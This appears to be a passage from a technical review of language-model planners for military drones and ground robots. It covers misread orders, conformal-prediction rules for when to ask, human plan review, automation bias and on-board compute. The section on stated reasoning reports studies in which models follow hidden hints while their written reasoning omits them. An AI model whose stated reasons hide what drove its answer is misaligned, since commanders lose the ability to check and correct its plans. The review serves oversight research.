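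They applied the rule to 951 cases in which a model had described a problem in mathematics and then written code that did not match. In 415 cases the code lacked a constraint from the mathematics, in 546 it had an extra one, and many cases had both problems. These counts are not general error rates, because every case already contained a mismatch. They also compare the model's code with its own mathematics, not with a user's request. But additions were at least as common as omissions in these cases, so a test that ignored additions would have missed many of the mismatches.

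Automatic code correction can make constraint errors more common. Zhang and colleagues tried three correction methods. Before any final check on whether to accept the correction, all three increased both the number of cases with missing constraints and the number with extra ones.

A good outcome is also poor evidence that the model understood the request. A convoy can reach the bridge safely on a quiet afternoon even if the drones couldn't see the road. In one aircraft assignment problem in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, the model found only two of the four constraints and wrongly added another, yet its solution was optimal. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested misstated the problem in up to 31.1% of the outputs that had the right final answer.

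The counts treat every constraint as equally important, although the altitude ceiling alone could ruin the watch and a slightly early start would hardly matter. They also miss ambiguities that the model resolves without flagging them, such as which road the convoy is on. To catch these, a scorer should make a second list of the questions the order leaves open and record whether the plan flagged each one.

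### When officers disagree about what an order implies

Deciding whether a constraint is "reasonably implied" requires judgment. One officer may think the order plainly requires the drones to stay away from the village, while another sees no reason for it. If people can't agree on the labels, a model's score will depend on who did the labeling.

This is a serious problem. In the study of the board game Risk, people did poorly at recovering players' goals from written strategies. Ji and colleagues concede that the smallest sufficient action may be debatable in a few of their tasks, even though those tasks are much more clear-cut than a military order.

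The disagreement can at least be measured. Several officers should label the constraints separately, with the same map, standing procedures and airspace rules in front of them. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

    kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two officers agree on 75% of the labels and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, which is moderate agreement. Constraints that the officers label differently should go into a separate "contested" group that counts neither for nor against the model. The model would still be scored on the clear cases, such as an altitude ceiling that keeps a drone from seeing the road or a robot that blocks the clinic, which few officers would accept.

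The commander who wrote the order should also list the intended constraints before seeing any plan, because it is easy to adopt a plan's sensible-looking suggestions after reading it. If none of the officers inferred a constraint that the commander intended, the order was at fault. A missed constraint is evidence against the model only if the officers could infer it.

None of the studies above did this for military orders, so it is still hard to know how much of a model's apparent error is disagreement among the people who judge it.

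## How a commander can check what the model understood

There is no complete record of what a commander meant to check the model's interpretation against, and the commander may not have decided some of it yet. A commander who writes "Keep radio traffic low" may never have considered whether a quadcopter should send a picture of a fallen tree, and will decide only when a tree falls or somebody asks.

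Researchers usually check what a model understood by writing down the right answer in advance. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) paired 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions and recorded one intended meaning for each pair. They concede that a real request, such as one for something sweet, may have several acceptable answers. A commander's order comes with no such record, so the commander has to supply the intended meaning, ideally before the vehicles leave.

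### What each check catches

| Check | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Backbrief in plain language | Quadcopters waiting for the convoy on the wrong road | A plan that differs from its own description |
| Map preview or simulation | A camera that faces a hillside | What the vehicles would do if a tree fell |
| List of assumptions | A guessed start time for the convoy | An assumption the model made without noticing |
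| Repeated sampling | A phrase the model reads differently on different runs | A mistake it makes every time |
| Second model as reviewer | A stated limit that the plan ignores | A misreading that both models share |
| Clarifying question | A gap the model has noticed | A clinic the model never considered |

A backbrief has to add something to the order. "The vehicles will watch the north road so that the convoy can reach the bridge by 1800" is accurate and useless, because it fits both readings of the order. This constructed version commits to one of them:

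> The convoy is on the north road and must reach the bridge by 1800. Quadcopter A watches the road from 1640 and B from 1720. The ground robot waits near the bridge, clear of the clinic entrance. The vehicles report only a threat or a blocked road. Nobody has confirmed the convoy's route or start time.

If the convoy is coming from the south, the commander will see the mistake in the first sentence. The last sentence briefly lists assumptions, which helps only with guesses the model can identify.

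If the model writes the backbrief separately from the plan, the two can disagree. Ordinary software should therefore fill in its vehicles, places and times from the task list that the vehicles will execute, and the model should write only the purpose and the assumptions.

A map preview can use the same task list. With terrain data, it could show that a quadcopter held below 120 meters sees only the ridge. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a similar method for robot arms. Software predicts where each of several possible movements would lead, and a model describes the results in words and picks the movement that fits the instruction. But a preview shows only the events someone chose to simulate, so if it shows the convoy arriving on a clear road, the commander doesn't learn what would happen if a fallen tree blocked the way.

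A commander can use repeated sampling, which means running the same order through the model many times and comparing the plans. If 12 of 20 runs put the convoy on the north road and eight have it coming from the south, the order is probably ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model understood the order, because every run can be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried 20 prompts with different examples, and in some cases the model never chose the right option. Twenty runs also take 20 times as much computing as one.

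A second model can catch careless omissions, but Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy warn that models used as reviewers are often overconfident and accept wrong actions that look plausible. The check may work better if the reviewer sees only the plan and writes the order that the plan appears to carry out. If the commander's order concerned a convoy and the reviewer's version doesn't mention one, the plan probably doesn't reflect the commander's purpose.

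### The Belgian design

*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes a design for the Royal Military Academy of Belgium that includes such checks. The operator speaks or types a short command, such as one to send two drones to patrol a perimeter. Software turns the command into a structured intent that lists the task type, place, time and any limits the operator stated. It then builds a plan from a fixed set of mission types and uses simple rules to divide the work among the drones, for example by splitting a search area. Before takeoff, it checks that the drones can do the task, will stay apart and will avoid no-fly areas.

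The operator can see the structured intent and a summary of the planned actions, and can confirm the plan, change it or abort the mission. Seeing the intent separately lets a commander tell whether an error came from interpreting the order or from planning the actions.

The design also avoids assumptions the operator hasn't stated. As with other fixed forms, this should prevent most invented constraints but leaves little room for common-sense inferences. As described, the structured intent also has no field for an order's purpose, so the operator might approve "observe the north road" without learning where the software predicts the convoy will be.

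De Cubber and Doroftei's paper is conceptual. It explains the principles and architecture but reports no test with operators, and it leaves better handling of ambiguity to future work.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A model that never asks questions will guess when a command is unclear, though one that asks about everything is a nuisance. *CLARA* (2026) reports that models that interpret images and text tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands when given no special guidance. Asking clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, but *CLARA* has not yet tested the method on moving robots.

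In 2023, Ren and colleagues proposed a statistical rule for when a robot should ask for help. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the letters, and the software uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score.

These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them using conformal prediction. This method looks at how the model did on past cases and sets a threshold that would have kept the right answer in most of them. Suppose a unit collects 400 past orders, has officers mark the correct reading of each, and permits an error rate of 15%. For each order, the software calculates:

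    score = 1 − the model's probability for the correct reading

A high score means that the model gave the correct reading little credit. The software sorts the 400 scores from smallest to largest and finds the threshold's position, rounding up:

    (400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85 → 341

The threshold is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the software keeps every reading of a new order that the model gives a probability of at least 0.10 (1 − 0.90). If only one reading remains, the vehicles act on it. If more than one remains, the software prompts the commander to choose.

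For the example order, the model might assign a probability of 0.72 to "the convoy is on the north road" and 0.21 to "the convoy is coming from the south". Both are likely enough to keep, so the software asks the commander which is correct. If the prompt had included the convoy's route, the probabilities might have been 0.96 and 0.02, and the vehicles could have left without a question.

If the new order comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The correct reading survives if the score falls within the first 341, which has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model leads to a looser threshold, so more readings survive and the commander gets more questions.

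This 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 orders that the unit might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold, chosen so that the rate is at least 85% for 99% of such sets. Their formula moves the threshold from the 341st score to about the 357th.

Each past plan with several steps gets the score of its worst step. One threshold then covers the whole plan, so small errors don't build up.

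In a kitchen test with a target of 85% correct plans, a real robot planned correctly in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of cases. When the researchers replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain letters, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases. In a food-sorting task with several steps and a target of only 75%, the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials, which would be too often for a commander who wants little radio traffic.

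### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee depends on new orders resembling the calibration orders. A unit might collect its 400 orders during exercises at home, then deploy to a country with different roads and an enemy who is trying to create situations the unit hasn't seen. The correct reading could then fall below the cutoff far more than 15% of the time. The software would give no sign of this, because it would still find one reading above the cutoff and act on it.

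*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that a robot's observations often change over time in ways that invalidate the standard method. Later methods adjust as conditions change, but they guarantee the target rate only over the long run, which gives a commander little assurance about a single convoy.

Even without any change, 85% is an average over all orders, and the software may do worse on unusual orders, which probably matter most. If nine tenths of a unit's orders are routine and the software keeps the right reading for 90% of them, it could keep the right reading for only 40% of the unusual ones and still average 85%.

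Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the relevant surroundings, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Calibration also requires someone to mark the correct reading of all 400 orders. Labeling took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, but officers may disagree about what a military order implies. The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels, and labels based on one commander's habits may not suit the next.

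### Asking fewer and better questions

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, retrained a small language model so that fewer wrong options would survive the threshold. They tested it in a simple grid world where a robot moves keys, balls and boxes. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Afterward, the results depended heavily on the reliability they demanded:

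| Target reliability | Steps with a question | Missions with no questions | Missions planned correctly, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

Raising the target from 85% to 96% improved the share of correct plans by two percentage points, but the share of missions with at least one question rose from about 8% to 62%. Wang and colleagues also tried 80 missions with different objects and a smaller grid, without recalibrating. The plans were correct 98.1% of the time, above the 95% target. The result is encouraging, but moving from keys to traffic cones is a mild change, and the theory doesn't guarantee the same result after a larger change.

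The method of Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the robot can't do. It adds "none of the above" to the predicted results. If several results remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to show it how to do the task. Without that distinction, a ground robot that can't climb a bank could keep asking the commander which route to take.

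*AmbiK* suggests that these methods may carry over poorly to harder instructions. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on four older models, including GPT-4. Most combinations of method and model asked for help almost never or almost always, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. Newer models would probably do better, but a military order is more like the instructions in *AmbiK* than those in the original KnowNo tests, which were short and involved only a few objects.

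Ivanova and colleagues also distinguish between gaps a robot should ask about and those it shouldn't. It should ask which of two mugs the user wants, since that is a matter of preference, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. Similarly, a commander would welcome a question about the convoy's route but would be annoyed by one about whether to block the clinic.

*Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that asks a question only if the answer could meaningfully change its plan. If it is unclear whether smoke is safe to fly through, for example, the drone plans one route for each possibility. If the planner scores the routes nearly the same and they follow nearly the same path, the drone flies on without asking. Otherwise, a language model writes the yes-or-no question expected to remove the most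 uncertainty.

In a simulated warehouse fire, the drone succeeded in every run and asked an average of 1.4 questions. A version that asked about every uncertainty also succeeded in every run but averaged 2.0 questions, and a version that never asked succeeded in 77% of runs. In 20 real flights to fetch medicine from one of several boxes, asking raised the success rate from 35% to 100%. That increase is unsurprising because the drone often couldn't know which box held the medicine without asking. The simulation result is more useful because the drone skipped some questions without failing.

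This approach suits the example order. The software should ask about the convoy's route because it changes where both quadcopters go. The software could also ask before launch whether a quadcopter may fly over the village. The answer matters only if something blocks the road, but before launch the commander can give it without a radio. Asking also makes the commander decide something the order left open.

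### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A commander can read it when checking a plan. If the reasoning mentions the clinic, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model took the clinic into account.

A model's written reasoning may not show a commander how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that stated reasoning is a faithful explanation only if its steps influenced the answer and it leaves out nothing important. Researchers can test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the model changes its answer to match the hint, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which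 models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Many things in a planner's prompt could act as hints. If a solved example in the prompt has a drone flying at 120 meters, the model might copy that number and then justify it by citing safety. A commander who reads that justification would look for a safety rule, even though the number came from the example.

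Another test is to remove steps from the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models this way. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on medical questions. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model may not need to write anything down to answer an easy question, but a commander can't treat that step as the cause of the plan.

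*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others. The studies mostly use questions with short answers, so they don't show how faithful a model's reasons for a convoy plan would be.

The model's stated reasoning can still help a commander find mistakes. If it places the convoy on the wrong road, that is worth knowing even if the sentence had no effect on the plan. But the reasoning is poor evidence that a plan is right. A better way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to and run the model again, as in the test that relabels the clinic as a warehouse. A unit's staff could do this before a mission, but would hardly have time at 1700, when a tree is blocking the road.

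### Approving a plan under time pressure

All of these checks depend on a person who may be tired, busy or inclined to trust the machine. Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, includes following bad advice and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

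In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

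Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it probably overstates the groups' distrust.

The cadets' low error rate is good news for military training, but approving a plan is a different task. The cadets answered before they received any advice, whereas a commander usually sees the model's answer first. The experiment also didn't measure whether the cadets would miss something the system left out, as a commander would by approving a plan that never mentions the clinic.

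*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plan review with 248 people and everyday tasks such as booking flights. Taking part in planning and execution helped people fix flawed plans, but it didn't make their trust match the quality of the results. Plausible plans misled them. Taking part also added to their mental workload, and in some tasks they made the plan worse. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that letting a model refine its plan can raise people's trust without improving their ability to judge the plan.

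Human review also appears to help in drone missions. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten operators ran simulated rescues with three drones. Before each mission, the interface showed a short summary of the plan and the code that would run, with the model's reasoning available on request. Operators could reject the plan and say what to change. With this review, 94% of missions succeeded rather than 62%, and missions took 463 seconds on average rather than 387.

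The improvement is large, but only part of it is relevant to misunderstood orders. Half of the failures without review came from wind zones that appeared after the mission had begun, so the operators were often adding new information. The mission was also the same each time and came with exact rules, which left little to misinterpret. It is unclear whether the review made the operators' work harder, because the paper's text doesn't match its table of results.

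*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that some earlier experiments on automation bias found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. The effort needed to make a correction also seems to matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work.

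Approving a plan usually takes one tap, while correcting it means typing an explanation and waiting for another plan. An interface could make correction easier by letting the commander tap the wrong line of the backbrief and choose another interpretation. It could also have the commander answer a question, such as which road the convoy is on, before seeing the machine's plan, as the cadets did.

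## Running the model on the vehicle or at the ground station

A commander can answer the vehicles' questions or correct their mistakes only while the radio link works. An enemy can jam the link at any time after the vehicles leave, and a hill can block it. Where the language model runs largely determines what the vehicles can still do without the link.

### Three places for the model

The model can run in a data center that the vehicles reach over a network. This lets designers use the most capable models and adds no weight to the vehicles. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) points out that a war can destroy the data center or the network, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime.

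A medium-sized model, with perhaps 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), can run at the ground station or on a lead vehicle. According to the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), drones often have to rely on ground computers for heavy processing, which adds a communication delay.

The remaining option is a small model on every vehicle, usually with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

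Where the model runs matters after departure because the order still has to be interpreted along the way. When a tree falls at 1700, the order's purpose, "so the convoy can reach the bridge", becomes important again, and a vehicle can use it only if it can reach a model.

| Where the model runs | Interpretation when an enemy jams the link | Replanning when an enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Stops; the vehicles have only their task list | Stops, except for what conventional software can do |
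| Ground station | The station can still interpret orders but can't send the results | Stops for every vehicle out of contact with the station |
| Lead vehicle | Continues for the original order; new orders don't arrive | Continues for vehicles in contact with the lead, until something happens to the lead |
| Each vehicle | Continues for the original order; new orders don't arrive | Continues, with a weaker model and only that vehicle's information |

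Separate models can also make incompatible choices. If both quadcopters see the tree and can't talk to each other, each may fly off to look for another road, assuming the other will stay. A fixed rule about who stays would prevent this, but someone has to write it before departure.

The Pennsylvania field robots ran everything on board except the model, which they reached through a remote connection. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team maintained that connection. The robots used mesh radios, which pass messages from one to the next, and the team carried extra relays to useful spots. A 5G or satellite link connected the mesh to the internet. Even so, one of the 14 ground missions failed because the robot lost its link.

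A robot that loses its link to the language model can still avoid obstacles and update its map, but it can't choose its next task. SPINE's fallbacks, asking the user for clarification or a new order, also need a link. Because the model can write several actions at a time, a designer could let a disconnected robot finish the ones it has already received.

A survey of robots that send their computing elsewhere found that most evaluations assumed an idealized, stable network (cited in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, 2026).

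### Losing the commander, the model or the position

Jamming can cause three different losses, and each calls for a different response.

| Loss | What can still work | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the commander | Navigation, and planning if the model is on board | Questions, approvals, reports and new orders |
| Contact with the model | Navigation, and direct commands from a person in radio range | Interpretation and replanning |
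| Satellite navigation | Interpretation and planning | Reliable positions, and every check that depends on them |

These losses can happen separately. If only the satellite internet link in the Pennsylvania system had failed, the operator might still have had radio contact with the robot, but neither could have reached the model. The operator would then have had to choose the robot's destinations. A robot with a model on board could keep planning after losing contact with the operator.

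The loss of satellite navigation affects some vehicles more than others. In the air-ground trials by Cladera and colleagues, the ground robot used satellite navigation to record its starting position, then tracked its own movement with a laser sensor. The aircraft used satellite positions throughout to place objects on the map. Without them, its map would quickly have become unreliable, while the ground robot's error would have grown more slowly.

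A false satellite signal can be worse than none, because the validator will check the plan against the wrong position. A drone could then pass its geofence check while flying over the village, and a better language model would not prevent this.

### How much memory and time a model needs

Two formulas give a rough idea of whether a model can run on a vehicle:

    memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8
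    tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / model size

A token is the fragment of text a model produces at each step, often a short word or part of a longer one. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from memory. The second formula holds because the processor must read the whole model once for every token, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

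Researchers often run models with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter, but rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the model to 4 GB. A board that reads 200 GB a second can then produce at most 50 tokens a second if it reads the whole model for each token, so a 400-token plan takes at least eight seconds.

Most of the studies use Nvidia's Jetson boards. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics* gives the specifications of the largest. These are the limits for the same 4 GB model:

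| Board | Memory | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second | Shortest time for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 26 | 16 s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 51 | 8 s |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 68 | 6 s |

On the smallest board, the model would take up half of the memory it shares with the cameras and mapping software. The AGX Orin draws 15 to 60 watts and the AGX Thor 40 to 130. NVIDIA plans to release a Thor module in early 2027 that has the same bandwidth as the current one but draws roughly half the power, so it would extend a drone's battery life more than it would speed up planning.

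Advertised speeds can be misleading. NVIDIA lists 83 tokens a second for a 32-billion-parameter model on Thor, but the formula gives a maximum of only 17 at 4 bits. The listed speed is probably the total for several requests handled at once, so a vehicle waiting for one plan wouldn't get it. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token are an exception to the formula. They need the memory of a large model but run more like a small one. NVIDIA lists 258 tokens a second for a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind.

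### Measured speeds and power

In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) came close to the limit on an AGX Orin with an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Heavily compressed models have mostly fallen well short of it. *T-SAR* (2025) reports the speed of one such model, which has 10 billion parameters at under 2 bits each, and Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured three others at 4 bits in *SLoSa*.

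| Source | Model size | Bits | Limit, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubwimana and Huang | 8 billion | 16 | 13 | 10 | About 25 W |
| *T-SAR* | 10 billion | About 1.6 | About 100 | 13 | 35 W |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 billion | 4 | 102 | 4.3 | 18 W |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | 4 | 51 | 5.0 | 23 W |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 billion | 4 | 29 | 3.6 | 26 W |

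Software probably explains much of the shortfall. Yu and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on an AGX Orin at 27 tokens a second, six times as fast as Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues' version ran at only 12 tokens a second even on a desktop graphics card.

Xu and colleagues report a typical wait of 16 to 22 seconds per plan, but their plans were only about 80 tokens long. At the same speeds, a 400-token plan would take about 80 to 110 seconds, and a convoy moving at 30 km/h on the north road would cover 700 to 900 meters in that time. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured, the same plan would take about 15 seconds.

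Models that reason before answering are even slower because they generate much more text. On general-knowledge questions, Kubwimana and Huang found that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took 87 seconds per answer, while a similar model without reasoning took under seven. The reasoning model was 5.7% more accurate, but it did 34% worse than the other model when they cut its output off at 128 tokens.

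Compressing their models to 4 bits made them two to five times as fast, but lowered accuracy by about 1% for the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models and by 6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A board can also write many answers at once with little added delay, because it reads the model once for all of them. In their tests, going from one answer to 64 roughly doubled the time. A vehicle could therefore run an order 20 times at once to check whether its model always interprets it the same way, and wait less than twice as long as for one run.

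A language model drains little of a drone's battery if it runs only occasionally. A single plan from the 8-billion-parameter model used about 355 joules, which would power a quadcopter that uses 200 watts to hover for less than two seconds. If that quadcopter can stay up for 40 minutes, a board drawing 23 watts throughout would cut the flight to about 36 minutes, and the two quadcopters in the example order would lose about eight minutes of watching between them. The board's weight also shortens the flight, and *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) still counts battery drain among the main risks of putting language models on drones.

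### What small planners lose

To reduce its dependence on the network, the Pennsylvania group used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The teacher was SPINE running on GPT-4o, and the student was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Ravichandran and colleagues tested the first version on 11 short planning problems. The student succeeded on 72.7%, compared with 100% for GPT-4o and 9.2% for the same small model before distillation.

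They then ran the student on a drone, with no outside computer. It carried out three of four orders correctly, but when told to check for construction in the northern parking lot, it went to the southern one. The operator could easily have corrected this with another message, but one reason to run the model on the drone is that such messages may not get through.

The student model also had trouble changing its plan when the map changed. When asked which places a drone couldn't see from above, it correctly listed the inside of a building and the ground under the trees, but wrongly included an open field.

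The second version did much better. In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent places and tasks. Software hid part of each place, and the planner had to discover it step by step, as a robot would. The team kept only the runs that finished and trained the small model on 3,200 of them. On a sample of 11 tasks, success fell from 90.9% to 63.6% when nothing was hidden, and to 45.5% when unfinished runs were not filtered out.

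On 45 tasks for ground robots and drones, the distilled planner succeeded 92% of the time and GPT-4o 98%. The difference depended on how much the order left out:

| Type of task | GPT-4o | Distilled planner | Small model, no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, find objects on a known map | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Full instructions, explore unknown ground | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Short order, find objects on a known map | 100% | 90% | 0% |
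| Short order, explore unknown ground | 83.3% | 75% | 0% |

Each row covers few tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the distilled planner matched its teacher only on the easiest kind of task, and a commander's order for unfamiliar ground is most like the tasks in the last row.

The paper's main result is that distilled planners reach over 93% of GPT-4o's performance in three settings. This ratio can be high even when both models usually fail. In simulated household tasks, the distilled planner succeeded 15.5% of the time and GPT-4o 16.5%.

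The distilled planner answered about as fast as GPT-4o did over a good wired connection, and more than a second faster when 200 milliseconds of network delay were added. In this test, the planner ran on the ground robot's workstation graphics card, so it would probably be slower on a small drone.

Xu and colleagues trained small models to plan under explicit safety constraints, such as doing one step before another. They used conventional planners to produce correct examples, then rewarded the models for plans that passed a formal checker. Before training, the models solved none of the 200 test problems, mostly because they got the output format or the actions' preconditions wrong. Afterward, they solved 70.5% to 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31%, but neither had been trained on the four types of puzzle, and none of the models could write out their reasoning during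 the test. The comparison shows how much training on a narrow task helps, but it is poor evidence that a small model understands orders better than a large one.

Most of the remaining failures were steps the robot couldn't have carried out, which a validator catches. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model revise rejected plans raised its success rate only from 74% to 77.5%, so a vehicle using it would need a fallback in more than a fifth of cases. The problems also stated every constraint, so they don't test whether a small model would account for an unstated one such as the clinic.

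In *From Queries to Plans*, a thesis on drone swarms, Manzelli fine-tuned Falcon3-10B, a 10-billion-parameter model, to turn a scenario and a list of vehicles into a timed mission plan. It was the weakest of the compared models before fine-tuning and the best afterward, but the ranking doesn't show how often the plans would have worked.

Training on military text can help a medium-sized model too. EdgeRunner 20B is an open OpenAI model that the company EdgeRunner AI trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents. In the company's own tests, FitzGerald and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 on infantry, medical, cyber and general military questions, in 12 combinations of subject and reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three, significantly worse in two, and statistically tied in seven. Some of the ties are weak evidence that the models are equal. On the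 cyber questions with medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the result counted as a tie because there were only 142 questions. The tests also measure knowledge, and a model that knows the doctrine on convoy escort may still be unable to plan an escort.

A robot that runs its planner on board may still need a network connection. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the robot for planning, but used GPT-4o over the internet to check from camera images whether a step had worked. If the connection were jammed, a robot with this design could still write a new plan, but it couldn't tell whether a step had failed and a new plan was needed.

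### Leaving with a checked plan

A compromise is to do the difficult interpretation before departure, while the commander is present and the best model is available. The vehicles then carry a plan that the commander has approved, with instructions for the most likely problems. For the example order, these might be:

| If this happens | Do this |
|---|---|
| Something blocks the road | One quadcopter flies back until a short warning gets through; the ground robot keeps watching |
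| The convoy is late | Keep watching until it reaches the bridge or the battery falls to its reserve |
| The second quadcopter doesn't arrive | The first stays until its reserve, then returns |
| The ground robot can't trust its position | Stop, unless it is blocking the road or the clinic entrance |
| No contact, and nothing on this list fits | Finish the current task, then return to the last place with a good signal |

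A validator can check every row in advance, for example that a quadcopter always has enough battery to carry the warning back. The commander can object to a row while it is still easy to change. The drone system PEACE already works partly like this, since its model writes the whole mission at the start. Uysal and colleagues note that PEACE logs the model's reasoning, the plan and the result of each step, so a commander could find out later what an isolated drone did.

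A commander's list of conditions and responses can't cover every situation. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, and the right response to a blocked road may be different if a quadcopter has already crashed. Each condition also needs a sensor and software that can recognize it. A camera system that recognizes fallen trees and parked trucks may not recognize a crowd carrying injured people across the road to the clinic, and the commander may not have thought to list that event.

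A small model on the vehicle could fill some of these gaps. The safest use would be to have it choose among the approved responses, which is much easier than writing a new plan and leaves less room for invention. Han and colleagues also recommend that designers plan how a system falls back from a remote model to a smaller one on board. They expect the smaller model to be more brittle.

### Acting on old intent

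Doctrine calls for an isolated subordinate to keep serving the purpose of the last order, but that purpose can also become outdated. Suppose the commander sends the convoy by another road at 1650 and the message never arrives. A lieutenant might notice that no trucks had come, hear fighting from an unexpected direction, and begin to doubt the order. A planner will do this only if its sensors pick up such signs and its designers designed it to look for them.

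The vehicles also need a way to detect that they have lost contact. The commander asked for little radio traffic, so an hour of silence could mean that all is well or that an enemy is jamming the link. The ground station could send a brief signal every few minutes, which the vehicles could receive without transmitting. If they missed several in a row, they would switch to their instructions for lost contact. However, regular signals could help an enemy find the station.

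Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that an isolated robot should be able to work alone for a while and then return to an area with a signal. That is a sensible default for a survey robot, but on the north road, returning could leave the convoy unwatched, so the right time to return depends on what the vehicle has seen. Staying is probably better if the road is clear, but if a tree has blocked it, the quadcopter should carry the warning back, as the aircraft in the Pennsylvania trials carried its map to the ground robot.

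Even ambitious plans for autonomous drones assume that a person will be available to help. Yuan and colleagues describe a future level of autonomy at which a language model flies the entire mission but must stay in contact with human pilots so that it can ask for help or hand over control.

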